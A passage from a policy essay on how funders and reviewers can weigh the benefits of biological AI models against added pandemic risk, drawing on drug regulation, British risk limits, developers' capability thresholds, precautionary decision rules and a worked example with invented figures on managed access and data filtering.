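| RSV, typical | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

None of the six projects dominates another, because the advanced laboratory is always safer and the typical one always cheaper. The agency could also choose from 27 safeguards, from $250 containers for needles to a $150,000 training program. After 50 rounds, the algorithm had found 25 plans on the frontier. Plans with more benefit generally had more risk, because funding more projects raises both. Jones and colleagues highlight one plan as an even balance. It funds every project except the H7N9 one at the advanced laboratory and costs $4.85 million before safeguards. All six projects would have cost only $6.35 million, so the budget wasn't the main obstacle to funding them all.

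The highlighted plan also shows a weakness in the toolkit, which adds up benefits even when projects overlap. The plan funds H5N1 and RSV research at both laboratories, so H5N1 gets 6 points for treatments instead of 3, but a second laboratory doing the same project would rarely double the benefit. A funder comparing AI models would face the same problem with two similar vaccine-design models.

Leaving out a criterion can hide a safeguard's value. In the list of safeguards, gloves, goggles and gowns cost $25,000 each and have no effect on any of the scored risks, so buying them wouldn't improve an optimizer's result. But gloves protect people from infection through the skin, which isn't one of the criteria.

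The toolkit's formula for safeguards also needs checking before anyone copies it. To give each extra safeguard a smaller effect, Jones and colleagues multiply the original risk by e^(−*r*), where *r* is the sum of the safeguards' reductions. At the typical laboratory, access control has an average *r* of 0.9 for loss of the virus, so it would cut the H5N1 risk from 8.7 to 3.5. Adding a security station in the lobby, with an *r* of 1.35, would bring it down to 0.9. However, users enter the reductions on the same scale as the risk, where a reduction of 0.9 would lower the risk by about a tenth, whereas the formula lowers it by about three fifths. Jones and colleagues don't describe a conversion between that scale and the one the formula uses.

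Most of the inputs were expert judgments, and too few real incidents have occurred to test the results. Jones and colleagues formulated a version that represents uncertainty explicitly but did not build it into the toolkit. That omission matters more for AI models, whose risks are much less certain than the price of a laboratory safeguard such as a security camera. The basic design would still suit a funder of AI models, with data filtering and managed access in place of the laboratory safeguards.

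### How drug regulators do it

Drug regulators weigh benefits and harms of different kinds in every approval, and the two best-known regulators both choose to keep them separate. In 2009, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began a project to improve its method. The project team examined three frameworks and 18 quantitative approaches, then tried multi-criteria decision analysis on five drugs under review. Small teams of assessors built each model in less than a day, and on average they rated the modeling above their usual process on all 20 survey questions. These ratings are encouraging, but they don't show that the models led to better decisions.

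The project's main product for everyday use was the effects table, which lists each important benefit and harm with its unit, its range, the results for each option and any remaining uncertainty. The table below shortens the European Medicines Agency's example for vandetanib, a drug for inoperable thyroid cancer:

| Effect | Range, worst to best | Placebo | Vandetanib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time before the cancer progresses or the patient dies | 0 to 60 months | 19.3 | 30.5 |
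| Patients with severe diarrhea | 100% to 0% | 2.0% | 10.8% |
| Patients with severe heart-rhythm problems | 100% to 0% | 1.0% | 13.4% |
| Patients with severe infections | 100% to 0% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

The assessors also noted that the main study was short for a drug that patients would take for a long time, so more heart problems might appear later.

A reader can see the trade-off without any weights, and can add weights to test it. With linear value functions and equal weights for the three harms, vandetanib scores higher on these four effects if the 60-month swing has more than about 1.9 times the weight of each harm. The full table also includes a second measure of the same delay in progression, which is useful to a reader, but adding both measures to a total would count the benefit twice.

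The effects table records the consequences in PrOACT-URL, a framework named for its eight steps: problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences, trade-offs, uncertainty, risk tolerance and linked decisions. Assessors first judge the balance as if the figures were exact, then consider how far uncertainty weakens it and how much risk is tolerable, for example because patients have no other treatment. Finally, they check the decision against similar past ones and ask what precedent it would set.

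In *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment*, Zafiropoulos, Pignatti and colleagues (2025) explain that the agency's report templates have followed this framework since 2011. They found 263 uncertainties in 64 published reports on cancer drugs, described inconsistently. Some reports gave a cause, such as the lack of a randomized trial, while others gave only a consequence, such as unknown efficacy. They propose recording each uncertainty's cause, what it affects, what kind of doubt it is, and how the regulator will deal with it. A reviewer of an AI model could do the same. Writing that "nobody has tested whether further training restores the filtered ability, so the developers will test it before release" is much more useful than writing that "the risk is uncertain."

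Under the European Medicines Agency's 2025 template, assessors give the final judgment in words, stating in one or two sentences whether the balance is positive or negative and why. The 2012 project team thought a full numerical model would be most useful in difficult or contentious cases, where the balance could tip either way or many effects conflict, and that the framework alone could be enough in simpler cases. Under NTI's guidance, funders also save effort by reviewing only proposals already shortlisted on merit and starting with a rapid screen to remove those with low risk.

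The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more skeptical of numerical weights. Its *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013) argues that weights require many judgments that are "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary", and that a complex model would hide a regulator's reasoning. It also says such models suit yes-or-no decisions best, whereas many approvals depend on conditions for managing a risk. The FDA instead describes the disease, the current treatments, the benefits, and the risks and ways to manage them. For each topic, reviewers record the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) keeps this structure. Companies may submit analyses that combine benefits and risks numerically, and these can inform a decision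 but don't determine it.

Every approval implies some weights, and written weights are easier to check, so the first objection is weaker than it looks. The point about conditions is a good reason not to score a drug or a model only once, but a reviewer can address it by scoring each set of conditions as a separate option, as with the release plans above.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

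Patients who take a drug usually get both its benefits and its side effects, and they can refuse it or stop if it doesn't help. The FDA therefore mainly asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended patients, and companies can survey patients about which trade-offs they would accept. The people at risk from a biological AI model include almost everyone, whether or not they benefit from it, so a survey of vaccine researchers wouldn't represent them.

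The agency does count harm to others in some cases. For vaccines and other products against infectious diseases, it considers the risk of transmission. For opioid painkillers, it considers misuse and accidental exposure among people other than the patients. Opioids are the closest parallel to a biological AI model, because both help their intended users but may be misused by others. However, the first serious misuse of an AI model could cause a pandemic, whereas opioid deaths happen one at a time and health authorities can count them, so a regulator can learn from the early ones and tighten the rules.

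Most cells in the vandetanib table contain a percentage of patients in a trial, whereas the most important cell in a table for an AI model, the added chance of a pandemic, would contain a disputed forecast. A regulator can approve a drug while some doubts remain, require further studies, and change the label or withdraw the drug if the results are bad. A funder can similarly change or withdraw access to a model under managed access, but not after an open release.

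## Decision rules that refuse some trades

Under almost every method so far, a large enough benefit makes up for any risk. For example, a model that would save twice as many lives has twice the break-even probability. Some decision rules restrict this trade-off. One sets a fixed limit on catastrophic risk that applies however large the benefit is. Other rules are for reviewers who don't trust the probabilities enough to multiply by them.

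### A limit that comes before the benefits

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable. In between, people may run a risk for its benefits but must keep it as low as reasonably practicable. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still treats this idea as central to its decisions.

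For a member of the public, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and the lower boundary is 1 in a million. HSE separately treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

HSE argues for an upper limit on risk mainly because everyone has a right to some level of protection, whereas comparing only costs and benefits does not limit the risk that people may have to bear. A fixed limit also helps reviewers of AI models, because developers can easily inflate a promised benefit, but doing so gains them nothing if the risk exceeds the limit.

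The two kinds of limit can lead to opposite conclusions about a pandemic. In the earlier example, the vaccine-design model under managed access with all the data adds an 80 in a million chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Such a pandemic would kill about 1 person in 800, so the model adds a 1 in 10 million chance of death for the average person, which is far below even HSE's lower boundary.

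The disaster limit gives the opposite result. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended that limit to other death tolls by assuming that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. On that assumption, the limit for 10 million deaths is 1 in a billion a year. The safest version of the vaccine model, with managed access and filtered data, adds a risk of 20 in a million spread over ten years. That is 2 in a million a year, or 2,000 times the limit.

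HSE warns that its disaster limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even dam failures. The limit is based on the risk from a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers judged barely tolerable after improvements. A funder therefore can't apply this limit to pandemics, and has to make a similar political judgment about them.

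One starting point is to apply HSE's reasoning to pandemics. HSE compared its lower boundary, a 1 in a million risk of death a year, with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. The boundary is therefore a ten-thousandth of the background risk. Natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, and a ten-thousandth of that rate is about 3 in a million a year. This gives people a specific figure to debate, though it makes more sense as a limit for all biological AI models together than for each one.

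### As low as reasonably practicable

A model that passes the limit is acceptable only if its developers also reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. British courts developed the meaning of that phrase. In the key case, Edwards v. The National Coal Board, the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine operator could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. According to HSE, the court held that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to remove it.

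The weighing deliberately favors safety, because an operator has to adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's withdrawn guidance expressed this as a factor, the cost of a measure divided by the value of the harm it prevents. The highest factor an operator has to accept is at least 1 and rises as the risk approaches the limit, with 10 as a suggested maximum. At the guidance's figure of £1.65 million per death, a safeguard that prevents two expected deaths is worth £3.3 million. With a factor of 3, the operator would have to pay up to £9.9 million for it.

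For an AI model, the largest cost of a safeguard is often the benefit it gives up. HSE's factor was meant for money, but a funder could apply it to lives as well, which would put a number on the extra weight that some people give to not causing harm. The plans from the previous section show how much this matters:

| Change of plan | Expected deaths avoided | Expected lives no longer saved | Factor at which the change becomes a duty |
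|---|---|---|---|
| Open release to managed access, all data | 3,200 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| All data to filtered data, managed access | 600 | 2,200 | 3.7 |
| Managed access with filtered data to no model | 200 | 1,800 | 9 |

A funder that counts all deaths equally uses a factor of 1, so it would require only managed access. With a factor of 5, it would also require filtering the data. With a factor of 10, it would have to abandon the model and let nine people die for each death it avoids. Few people would defend that, so a funder should reserve the highest factors for models close to the limit. It should also publish the factor before seeing any proposals, since "reasonably practicable" can otherwise mean whatever the developers are willing to do.

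### Just above and just below

Any fixed limit treats some models with nearly identical risks differently. Suppose a funder refuses every model that adds more than a 100-in-a-million chance of a pandemic. A model at 99 that would save 5,000 people advances to the next stage, while a model at 101 that would save 50,000 does not. If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, the second model causes only 20 more expected deaths than the first.

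The estimates aren't precise enough to justify the distinction either. In the survey described earlier, forecasters' estimates of the overall pandemic risk differed by a factor of 200, so whether a model falls above or below the limit could easily depend on which forecaster is chosen. Developers also have a strong reason to argue an estimate of 101 down to 99, but little reason to reduce a risk that is already at 60.

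A rising factor removes some of this arbitrariness, because crossing the limit changes less if the funder already demands much more of a model at 99 than of one at 60. HSE also describes its limits as guidelines to interpret with common sense rather than rigid benchmarks. But if the funder makes exceptions for good enough reasons, people will come with such reasons, and the funder will lose the protection against inflated benefits that made the limit attractive. A sensible compromise is to allow exceptions only if someone outside the review approves them and publishes the reason.

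The funder also has to specify which estimate counts. If the central estimate has to be below the limit, about half of the models estimated to be just under it will actually be above it. Requiring a higher estimate, such as one that only a tenth of forecasters exceed, to be below the limit builds in a margin. It also penalizes models whose risk is merely hard to estimate, which gives developers a reason to pay for better tests.

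### Many models, each under the limit

A limit on the risk from each model has the same weakness as a cutoff for tiny probabilities. Twenty models that each add a risk of 80 in a million would all pass a limit of 100 in a million, but together they would add a risk of about 1 in 625.

Safety regulators define what counts as one activity so that a company can't pass by presenting one plant as ten small ones. HSE assesses all the chemical units that one company controls at a site together, and treats a whole cross-country pipeline as one activity. AI models have no site boundary, so a developer could release five specialized models instead of one general model and submit each for separate review.

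A funder can instead set a budget for the total risk it will add, for example 500 in a million over ten years. Only six of the twenty models would fit. The funder would then choose the six that save the most lives relative to the risk they add, so benefits would affect which models it funds but couldn't raise the total. Funders are well placed to do this because they see many proposals at once, as in the toolkit from Jones and colleagues.

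If the funder approves models in the order they arrive, mediocre early proposals can use up the risk budget before a much better one comes along, so the funder should keep some of it in reserve. The reviewer should also estimate how much risk each model adds to the ones already approved, because risks don't simply add up. A second model with the same ability as the first may add very little, while a model that designs sequences and an agent that runs laboratory equipment could be much more dangerous together than apart.

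The hardest problem is that nobody controls the total pandemic risk worldwide. A funder that stays within its risk limit may only leave room for less careful funders, and every developer can argue that its own model makes little difference. AI companies already face this problem with their general-purpose models.

### Developers' capability thresholds

Most leading AI companies have safety policies that rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, compares the policies of 12 developers. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes an emerging consensus on a core threshold for biology. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports strong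 support for "if-then" thresholds at a 2025 workshop of about 25 experts.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists (a few hundred, for example) whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's.

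OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, draws similar lines. Its middle tier covers models that help novices create known threats, and its top tier covers models that enable experts to create highly dangerous new ones or that complete the whole process without human help. For the middle tier, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline like the one suggested earlier. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, which is a simple way to add a safety margin.

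These thresholds aren't risk limits, because crossing one usually leads to more safeguards rather than a refusal. Any refusal comes later, when the company judges the remaining risk. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if that risk exceeds an acceptable level. It describes this judgment in terms of the scale and probability of harm and the strength of the safeguards, and doesn't mention benefits. Google DeepMind's test is similar. According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, before general release a model with critical capabilities needs a documented argument that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level.

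Anthropic openly considers the benefits of its models and promises to explain in regular reports whether those benefits justify the risks it has identified, and why. Meta also considers benefits, according to the policy text in ConductAtlas' *Meta Frontier AI Framework* (2026). In an earlier version of the policy, however, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

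The difference between the companies may be smaller than it looks, because they leave "acceptable" largely undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. If a company never states its limit, outsiders can't tell whether it has moved that limit for an attractive product. Some of the policies have changed since that assessment, but OpenAI's 2026 framework still doesn't define "acceptable" with a number.

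*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes its thresholds less abrupt by adding "tracked capability levels" below the critical ones. A model that reaches a tracked level gets an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk.

Anthropic's policy also shows how risk from other developers can weaken a limit. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The 2026 version drops that commitment, on the grounds that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic may now justify a model partly by how little it adds to the risk from other companies' models. If it does this when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish an analysis of the benefits and of its competitors, and its board must approve any decision that relies heavily on the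 comparison. These checks are useful, but if every company reasons this way, all of them can proceed while the total risk keeps rising. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

A reviewer of a biological AI model can copy the form of these thresholds more easily than their wording, because the thresholds mostly describe help with the whole process of making a weapon, and a biological model may help only with the design.

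### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Under maximin, the reviewer chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely any outcome is.

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the US debate (Selgelid 2016), gives an invented example in which maximin reverses the expected-value answer. Without certain experiments on H5N1 bird flu, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, so the expected toll is 10 million. The experiments have an even chance of producing control measures that would cut the natural pandemic's toll from 100 million to 40 million. They also add a 1.1% chance of a pandemic from an accident or misuse, including a 0.06% chance of one that kills 2.5 billion. The expected toll with the experiments is 9.66 million, slightly lower than without them. Under maximin, however, the experiments should not go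 ahead, because the worst outcome with them is 2.5 billion deaths, compared with 100 million without them.

Many people would agree with that answer. Selgelid compares it to a bet on one roll of a die, in which you lose $100,000 on a six and win $20,001 on anything else. The bet is worth 83 cents on average, but almost nobody would take it if they could lose their house as a result.

Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes. Selgelid points out that a reviewer using it would reject research with enormous and likely benefits if its worst outcome were slightly worse than the alternative's, even if that outcome were less likely.

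In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to limit maximin to cases where it makes sense. He adapted three conditions from John Rawls: the decision makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome maximin guarantees, and the options they would reject have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic, so that nobody can block an option with a far-fetched story.

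These conditions fit some decisions about AI models well. For example, the developers of a soybean model might want to include data on dangerous human viruses because it might improve the predictions a little. Nobody knows how much risk the data would add, a model trained without it would bring nearly all of the benefit, and a pandemic would be intolerable. A reviewer can therefore refuse the data without calculating whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

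The vaccine-design model fails the second condition, because the thousands of lives it might save are a large gain. It arguably fails the third as well, because not building the model, the option maximin is supposed to favor, could leave people without a vaccine in a natural pandemic. The first condition is doubtful too, because the forecasts are poor but not worthless. And although the rule was supposed to work without estimates of likelihood, a reviewer needs at least rough ones to decide which threats are realistic.

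*There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim that the rule matches our intuitions about standard cases of precaution, and argues that no single rule can. It suggests that a variety of precautionary practices, like those in navigation, works better. Gardiner's conditions are still a good test of whether a reviewer can safely ignore the probabilities.

### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle covers a family of rules. A mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Applied to AI models, this version means that developers can't refuse a cost-effective safeguard just because nobody has proved the danger, but it doesn't rule out any model.

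The strongest version of the precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm. As Selgelid recounts, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that this rule forbids everything, because inaction can cause serious harm too. Genetically modified crops might damage the environment, but without them there might be famines. A vaccine-design model might help someone start a pandemic, but without it a natural pandemic might kill more people. Sunstein thinks people find the strong rule appealing because they notice some dangers more readily than others. People reviewing a model, for example, can picture a deliberate pandemic much more easily than a vaccine that arrives six months late.

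Sunstein proposed a narrower rule against catastrophes that applies only when their likelihood is above some threshold. This avoids paralysis in most cases, but it brings back the problem of where to set the threshold. The philosopher Steve Clarke pointed out that the rule can still contradict itself, because it forbids both building a model and not building it if each carries a large enough chance of catastrophe. Clarke also asked why cost-benefit analysis needs a precautionary supplement, since it already counts serious risks.

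One argument for a precautionary rule is that cost-benefit analysis sometimes can't produce a result. Hopster defends precaution for those situations, using climate policy as the example, and agrees with Gardiner that the threat has to be a realistic possibility. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) discusses Martin Peterson's opposing argument that the precautionary principle becomes incoherent when stated precisely.

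For a reviewer, the useful part of precaution is that it shifts the burden of proof. A developer who wants to publish the weights of a model trained on sensitive viral data could be required to show that the safeguards survive further training, instead of the reviewer having to show that they don't. Sunstein's objection still applies if no developer can meet the standard, so the reviewer should state in advance which tests would be enough.

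### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described another way to decide without trusted probabilities in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In robust decision making, analysts test each plan in many plausible futures, often thousands, and look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of them.

One way to compare the plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. The table uses the vaccine-design model again and varies only the expected harm. Each middle column gives the expected lives saved minus expected deaths:

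| Plan | Harm is a tenth of the estimate | Harm is as estimated | Harm is ten times the estimate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release, all data | 4,600 | 1,000 | −35,000 | 35,000 |
| Managed access, all data | 3,920 | 3,200 | −4,000 | 4,000 |
| Managed access, filtered data | 1,780 | 1,600 | −200 | 2,820 |
| Don't build the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,600 |

Managed access with filtered data has the smallest maximum regret. It isn't the best plan in any of the three futures, but it is never much worse than the best one. A reviewer who trusted the central estimate would include all the data, and one who used maximin on these figures would not build the model.

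The result depends on which futures the analysts include. Without the last column, managed access with all the data has the smallest maximum regret, at 680. If they add a future in which the harm is a hundred times the estimate, not building the model has the smallest maximum regret. Analysts who leave out probabilities therefore still have to judge which futures are plausible enough to test.

Lempert and his colleagues would reply that the ranking matters less than finding out when a plan fails. Here, managed access with all the data does more harm than good if the harm is more than five times the estimate, and the filtered version does if it is more than nine times. The reviewers can then discuss something specific, such as whether a stolen copy of the weights could make the model five times as dangerous. They can also improve the plan. The developers might start with all the data and agree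 to switch to the filtered version if warning signs such as an attempted theft appear, though this works only while they still control the model.

### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in a 1974 paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, that it can be worth delaying a step that nobody can undo. Their example was the development of a natural area. If the owners preserve it this year, they can still develop it next year, but if they develop it this year, they can't preserve it next year. Preserving it therefore has extra value, because the owners may learn something in the meantime that changes their decision. This holds even for people who care only about the average outcome.

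Publishing a model's weights is a step of this kind. Suppose a model is already available through managed access. Releasing it openly would save another 1,000 people over ten years if it is safe, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case release would cause a net 6,000 deaths. Release would save 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 6,000 = 300 people on average, so by an ordinary expected-value calculation it is better than permanent restriction.

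But the developers could wait two years and test the model. If it is safe, they release it and save 800 people in the remaining eight years. If it is dangerous, they keep it restricted and lose nothing. Waiting therefore saves 0.9 × 800 = 720 people on average, more than twice as many as releasing it now.

The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what the developers learn. If they waited two years, learned nothing and released the model anyway, the average would fall to 240. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the tests have more than a one-in-eight chance of catching a dangerous model. A plan to wait should therefore specify what the developers will test and when they will decide. Otherwise they can always find a reason to wait longer, and a temporary restriction becomes permanent.

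The information also has to come before a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries improved their safety by learning from accidents, but that AI developers may not get that chance if the harm is global or irreversible. For biological models, the evidence would have to come from tests, attempted misuse under managed access, and experience with weaker models.

Waiting also does irreversible harm, since people who die for lack of a vaccine can't benefit from a later release. Arrow and Fisher's argument applies most clearly when managed access already provides most of the benefit, as it does for the vaccine model. It is weaker when scientists in poor countries can't access the service, or when another team is about to publish an equivalent model, because then delay preserves very little.

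### Degrees of acceptability

Selgelid doubted that any one of these rules was correct. The US biosecurity advisory board wanted every project to meet all eight of its principles. Selgelid's analysis for the board also had eight considerations, but treated each as a matter of degree:

| Consideration | A project is more acceptable if |
|---|---|
| Research imperative | It addresses a more important public health question |
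| Proportionality | People can be more confident that it will answer the question and that the benefits will outweigh the risks |
| Minimization of risks | No safer research would bring the same benefit, and the scientists have taken reasonable precautions |
| Manageability of risks | Authorities could control the harm if something went wrong |
| Justice | The people at risk also stand to benefit, and would get compensation for harm |
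| Good governance | The decision reflects the public's values and attitude to risk |
| Evidence | The claims about risks, benefits and public values have better support |
| International outlook | Other countries accept the research and have had a say |

This avoids an arbitrary cutoff. Selgelid argued that nobody can say exactly how risky a study must be to count as "extraordinarily risky", or how important a question must be to justify it. It is much easier to agree that a riskier study needs a more important question.

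Selgelid handled rights in the same way. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only as part of a fair system that works to that person's advantage. Taken strictly, this could rule out most science, because some of the people at risk gain much less from it than others. Selgelid suggested that overriding the right is more acceptable the fairer the system is and the more it benefits those exposed. By this test, a vaccine model is easier to justify if its developers have agreed to share the vaccine with poor countries.

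Selgelid considered expected value and maximin both reasonable goals, along with maximax, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome. Maximax might favor a project with a small chance of producing a vaccine against all strains of flu, provided its downside was only slightly worse than that of the alternatives. Selgelid suggested giving maximin more weight when the stakes are high, and expected value more weight when the stakes are low or the same gamble comes up many times. By that standard, a funder should lean towards maximin when deciding whether to release the weights of a dangerous model, and towards expected value for the many small decisions about models that pose little risk.

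The drawback is that a funder has to say yes or no, and a position on a spectrum doesn't determine which. As in a weighted sum, an important question and excellent governance could also make up for a risk that nobody could manage. Selgelid accepted that no exact formula would settle the hard cases, and wanted the decision to reflect the public's attitude to risk. That again leaves out people in other countries unless someone consults them.

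These judgments also require competent reviewers. Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025), in *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, note that earlier federal reviews of enhanced pathogens involved a multidisciplinary board that included a bioethicist. The May 2025 executive order made local biosafety committees central to identifying dangerous work, and its definition of such work depends on how serious the consequences for society would be. Delarosa and colleagues suggest a layered review to help assess those consequences. A university reviewing an AI model would need similar help, because a laboratory safety committee has little experience of deciding how much risk the rest of the world should bear.

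## A review worked through from start to finish

Suppose a funder receives a proposal for a biological AI model that would predict how mutations change viruses. The developers want to use it to design vaccines for people and control livestock diseases. They would train it on public protein sequences and their own unpublished measurements of viruses that infect people. The proposal meets both triggers that Hanke and colleagues suggest, because the model could probably predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity and the measurements are sensitive data. The funder asks five reviewers to assess the proposal before training starts.

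### Five plans and their effects

The reviewers start by listing what the developers could do. They estimate the effects over ten years, compared with what people could do with existing tools. All the figures are invented:

| Plan | Expected lives saved | Farm losses averted | Added chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release, all data | 5,000 | $400 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Open release, all data, a year later | 4,500 | $360 million | 1 in 1,000 |
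| Open release, filtered data | 2,500 | $350 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Managed access, all data | 4,000 | $300 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Don't build the model | 0 | $0 | 0 |

Filtering here means leaving out the data on viruses that infect people, which halves the number of lives saved but only slightly reduces the benefit to farmers. Managed access would preserve most of the lives saved but reduce the benefit to farmers more, because most vaccine researchers would apply for access and many small veterinary laboratories wouldn't.

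The reviewers can drop the delayed release at once. It is a dominated option because it saves fewer lives and prevents less farm loss than releasing the same model now, and is just as risky. Waiting to test the model first would be a different plan, with different figures.

The other four plans involve trade-offs. The reviewers compare lives first, because lives count among both the benefits and the risks. If a pandemic would kill 10 million people, open release's 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, 5,000 more than the number of lives it saves. Managed access causes 1,000 expected deaths but saves a net 3,000 lives, and filtering causes 500 but saves a net 2,000.

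The death toll is very uncertain, so the reviewers repeat the calculation with others. The table gives the net number of lives saved:

| Mean deaths in a pandemic | Open release | Filtered data | Managed access | Not built | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4,000 | 2,450 | 3,900 | 0 | Open release |
| 10 million | −5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0 | Managed access |
| 40 million | −35,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 | Filtered data |
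| 60 million | −55,000 | −500 | −2,000 | 0 | Not built |

Managed access is best if the death toll is between about 1.1 million and 30 million. Filtering is best between 30 and 50 million, and above that the developers shouldn't build the model. The reviewers should use the mean toll, which was 178 million in the earlier example with the heaviest tail. At that level, not building the model is clearly the best option, unless many of the lives it would save are also in very large pandemics.

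The reviewers also need to know how wrong the 1 in 10,000 for managed access could be. Suppose vetted users add almost no risk, and the main danger is that someone steals or leaks the weights. A leaked copy is roughly as dangerous as an open release, so a 10% chance of a leak gives a 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic. If the chance of a leak is 20%, managed access ties with filtering at 2,000 net lives. A security engineer can help judge whether a university could keep a file secret for ten years, which is easier than judging a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic directly.

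### Adding the limit and the farms

If the funder has a fixed limit on risk, the answer may change. A limit of 1 in 15,000 would rule out managed access and leave filtering as the best remaining plan. The funder may still want the limit, but it should know that if a pandemic would kill 10 million people, keeping to the limit would save 1,000 fewer lives on net.

The developers could also try to bring managed access under the limit. By the reasoning above, they would have to cut the chance of a leak from 10% to below 6.7%. That gives them a target for their security budget, though no one can reliably tell a 10% chance of a leak from a 7% one.

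The farm losses matter much less. Filtering averts $50 million more in farm losses than managed access, but managed access saves 1,000 more lives on net, so the farm losses would change the choice only if the funder valued a life at less than $50,000. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $13.7 million. Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths a year with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. Any plausible value gives the same answer, so the reviewers don't need swing weights or an agreed exchange rate between lives and money.

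This changes when the two plans are nearly tied. If the mean toll is 29 million, managed access leads by only 50 lives, and the effect on farms outweighs that lead if a life is valued at less than $1 million.

A review that includes money saved on farms should also include money lost in a pandemic. If a pandemic did $10 trillion of economic damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion under managed access and $500 million with filtering. Together with the farm losses, this gives filtering a $550 million advantage and raises the tipping point from $50,000 to $550,000 a life. Managed access still comes out ahead, but by a much smaller margin than when only the farm figures are counted.

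Running costs belong in the same column. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, recommend "trusted research environments" for the most sensitive data. Scientists send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and get back only checked results. Health researchers in England and the United States already work this way with patient records. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that these systems are expensive to run, especially at the computing scale AI requires, and want Congress to fund a platform that small laboratories can use. In the example, a service costing $5 million a year would add another $50 million to the case for filtering.

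The reviewers recommend that the funder support the model trained on all the data, under managed access, because that saves the most lives on balance if the mean death toll is between about 1 million and 30 million. The developers should not publish the weights. They should pay for an outside security audit before launch, and switch to the filtered version if the auditors put the chance of a leak above 20%. A funder with a limit of 1 in 15,000 should approve only the filtered version, unless the audit supports a chance of a leak below 6.7%.

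### What filtering removes and what it costs

The filtered model's risk of 1 in 20,000 is 5% of the risk from open release, so the reviewers have assumed that filtering removes 95% of that risk. It has to remove at least 93% to meet the limit. If it removes only 75%, the filtered model causes as many expected deaths as it prevents.

The most direct evidence comes from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained pairs of protein models that differed only in whether their training data included viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They tested each pair on filling in hidden parts of a protein, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which parts of a folded protein touch each other.

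Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. For the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements, with no real change across 186 non-viral sets. The gap widened as the models grew, with the filtered models improving 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones. This matters for a review before training, because a filter that had little effect on an earlier, smaller model may have more on a larger one.

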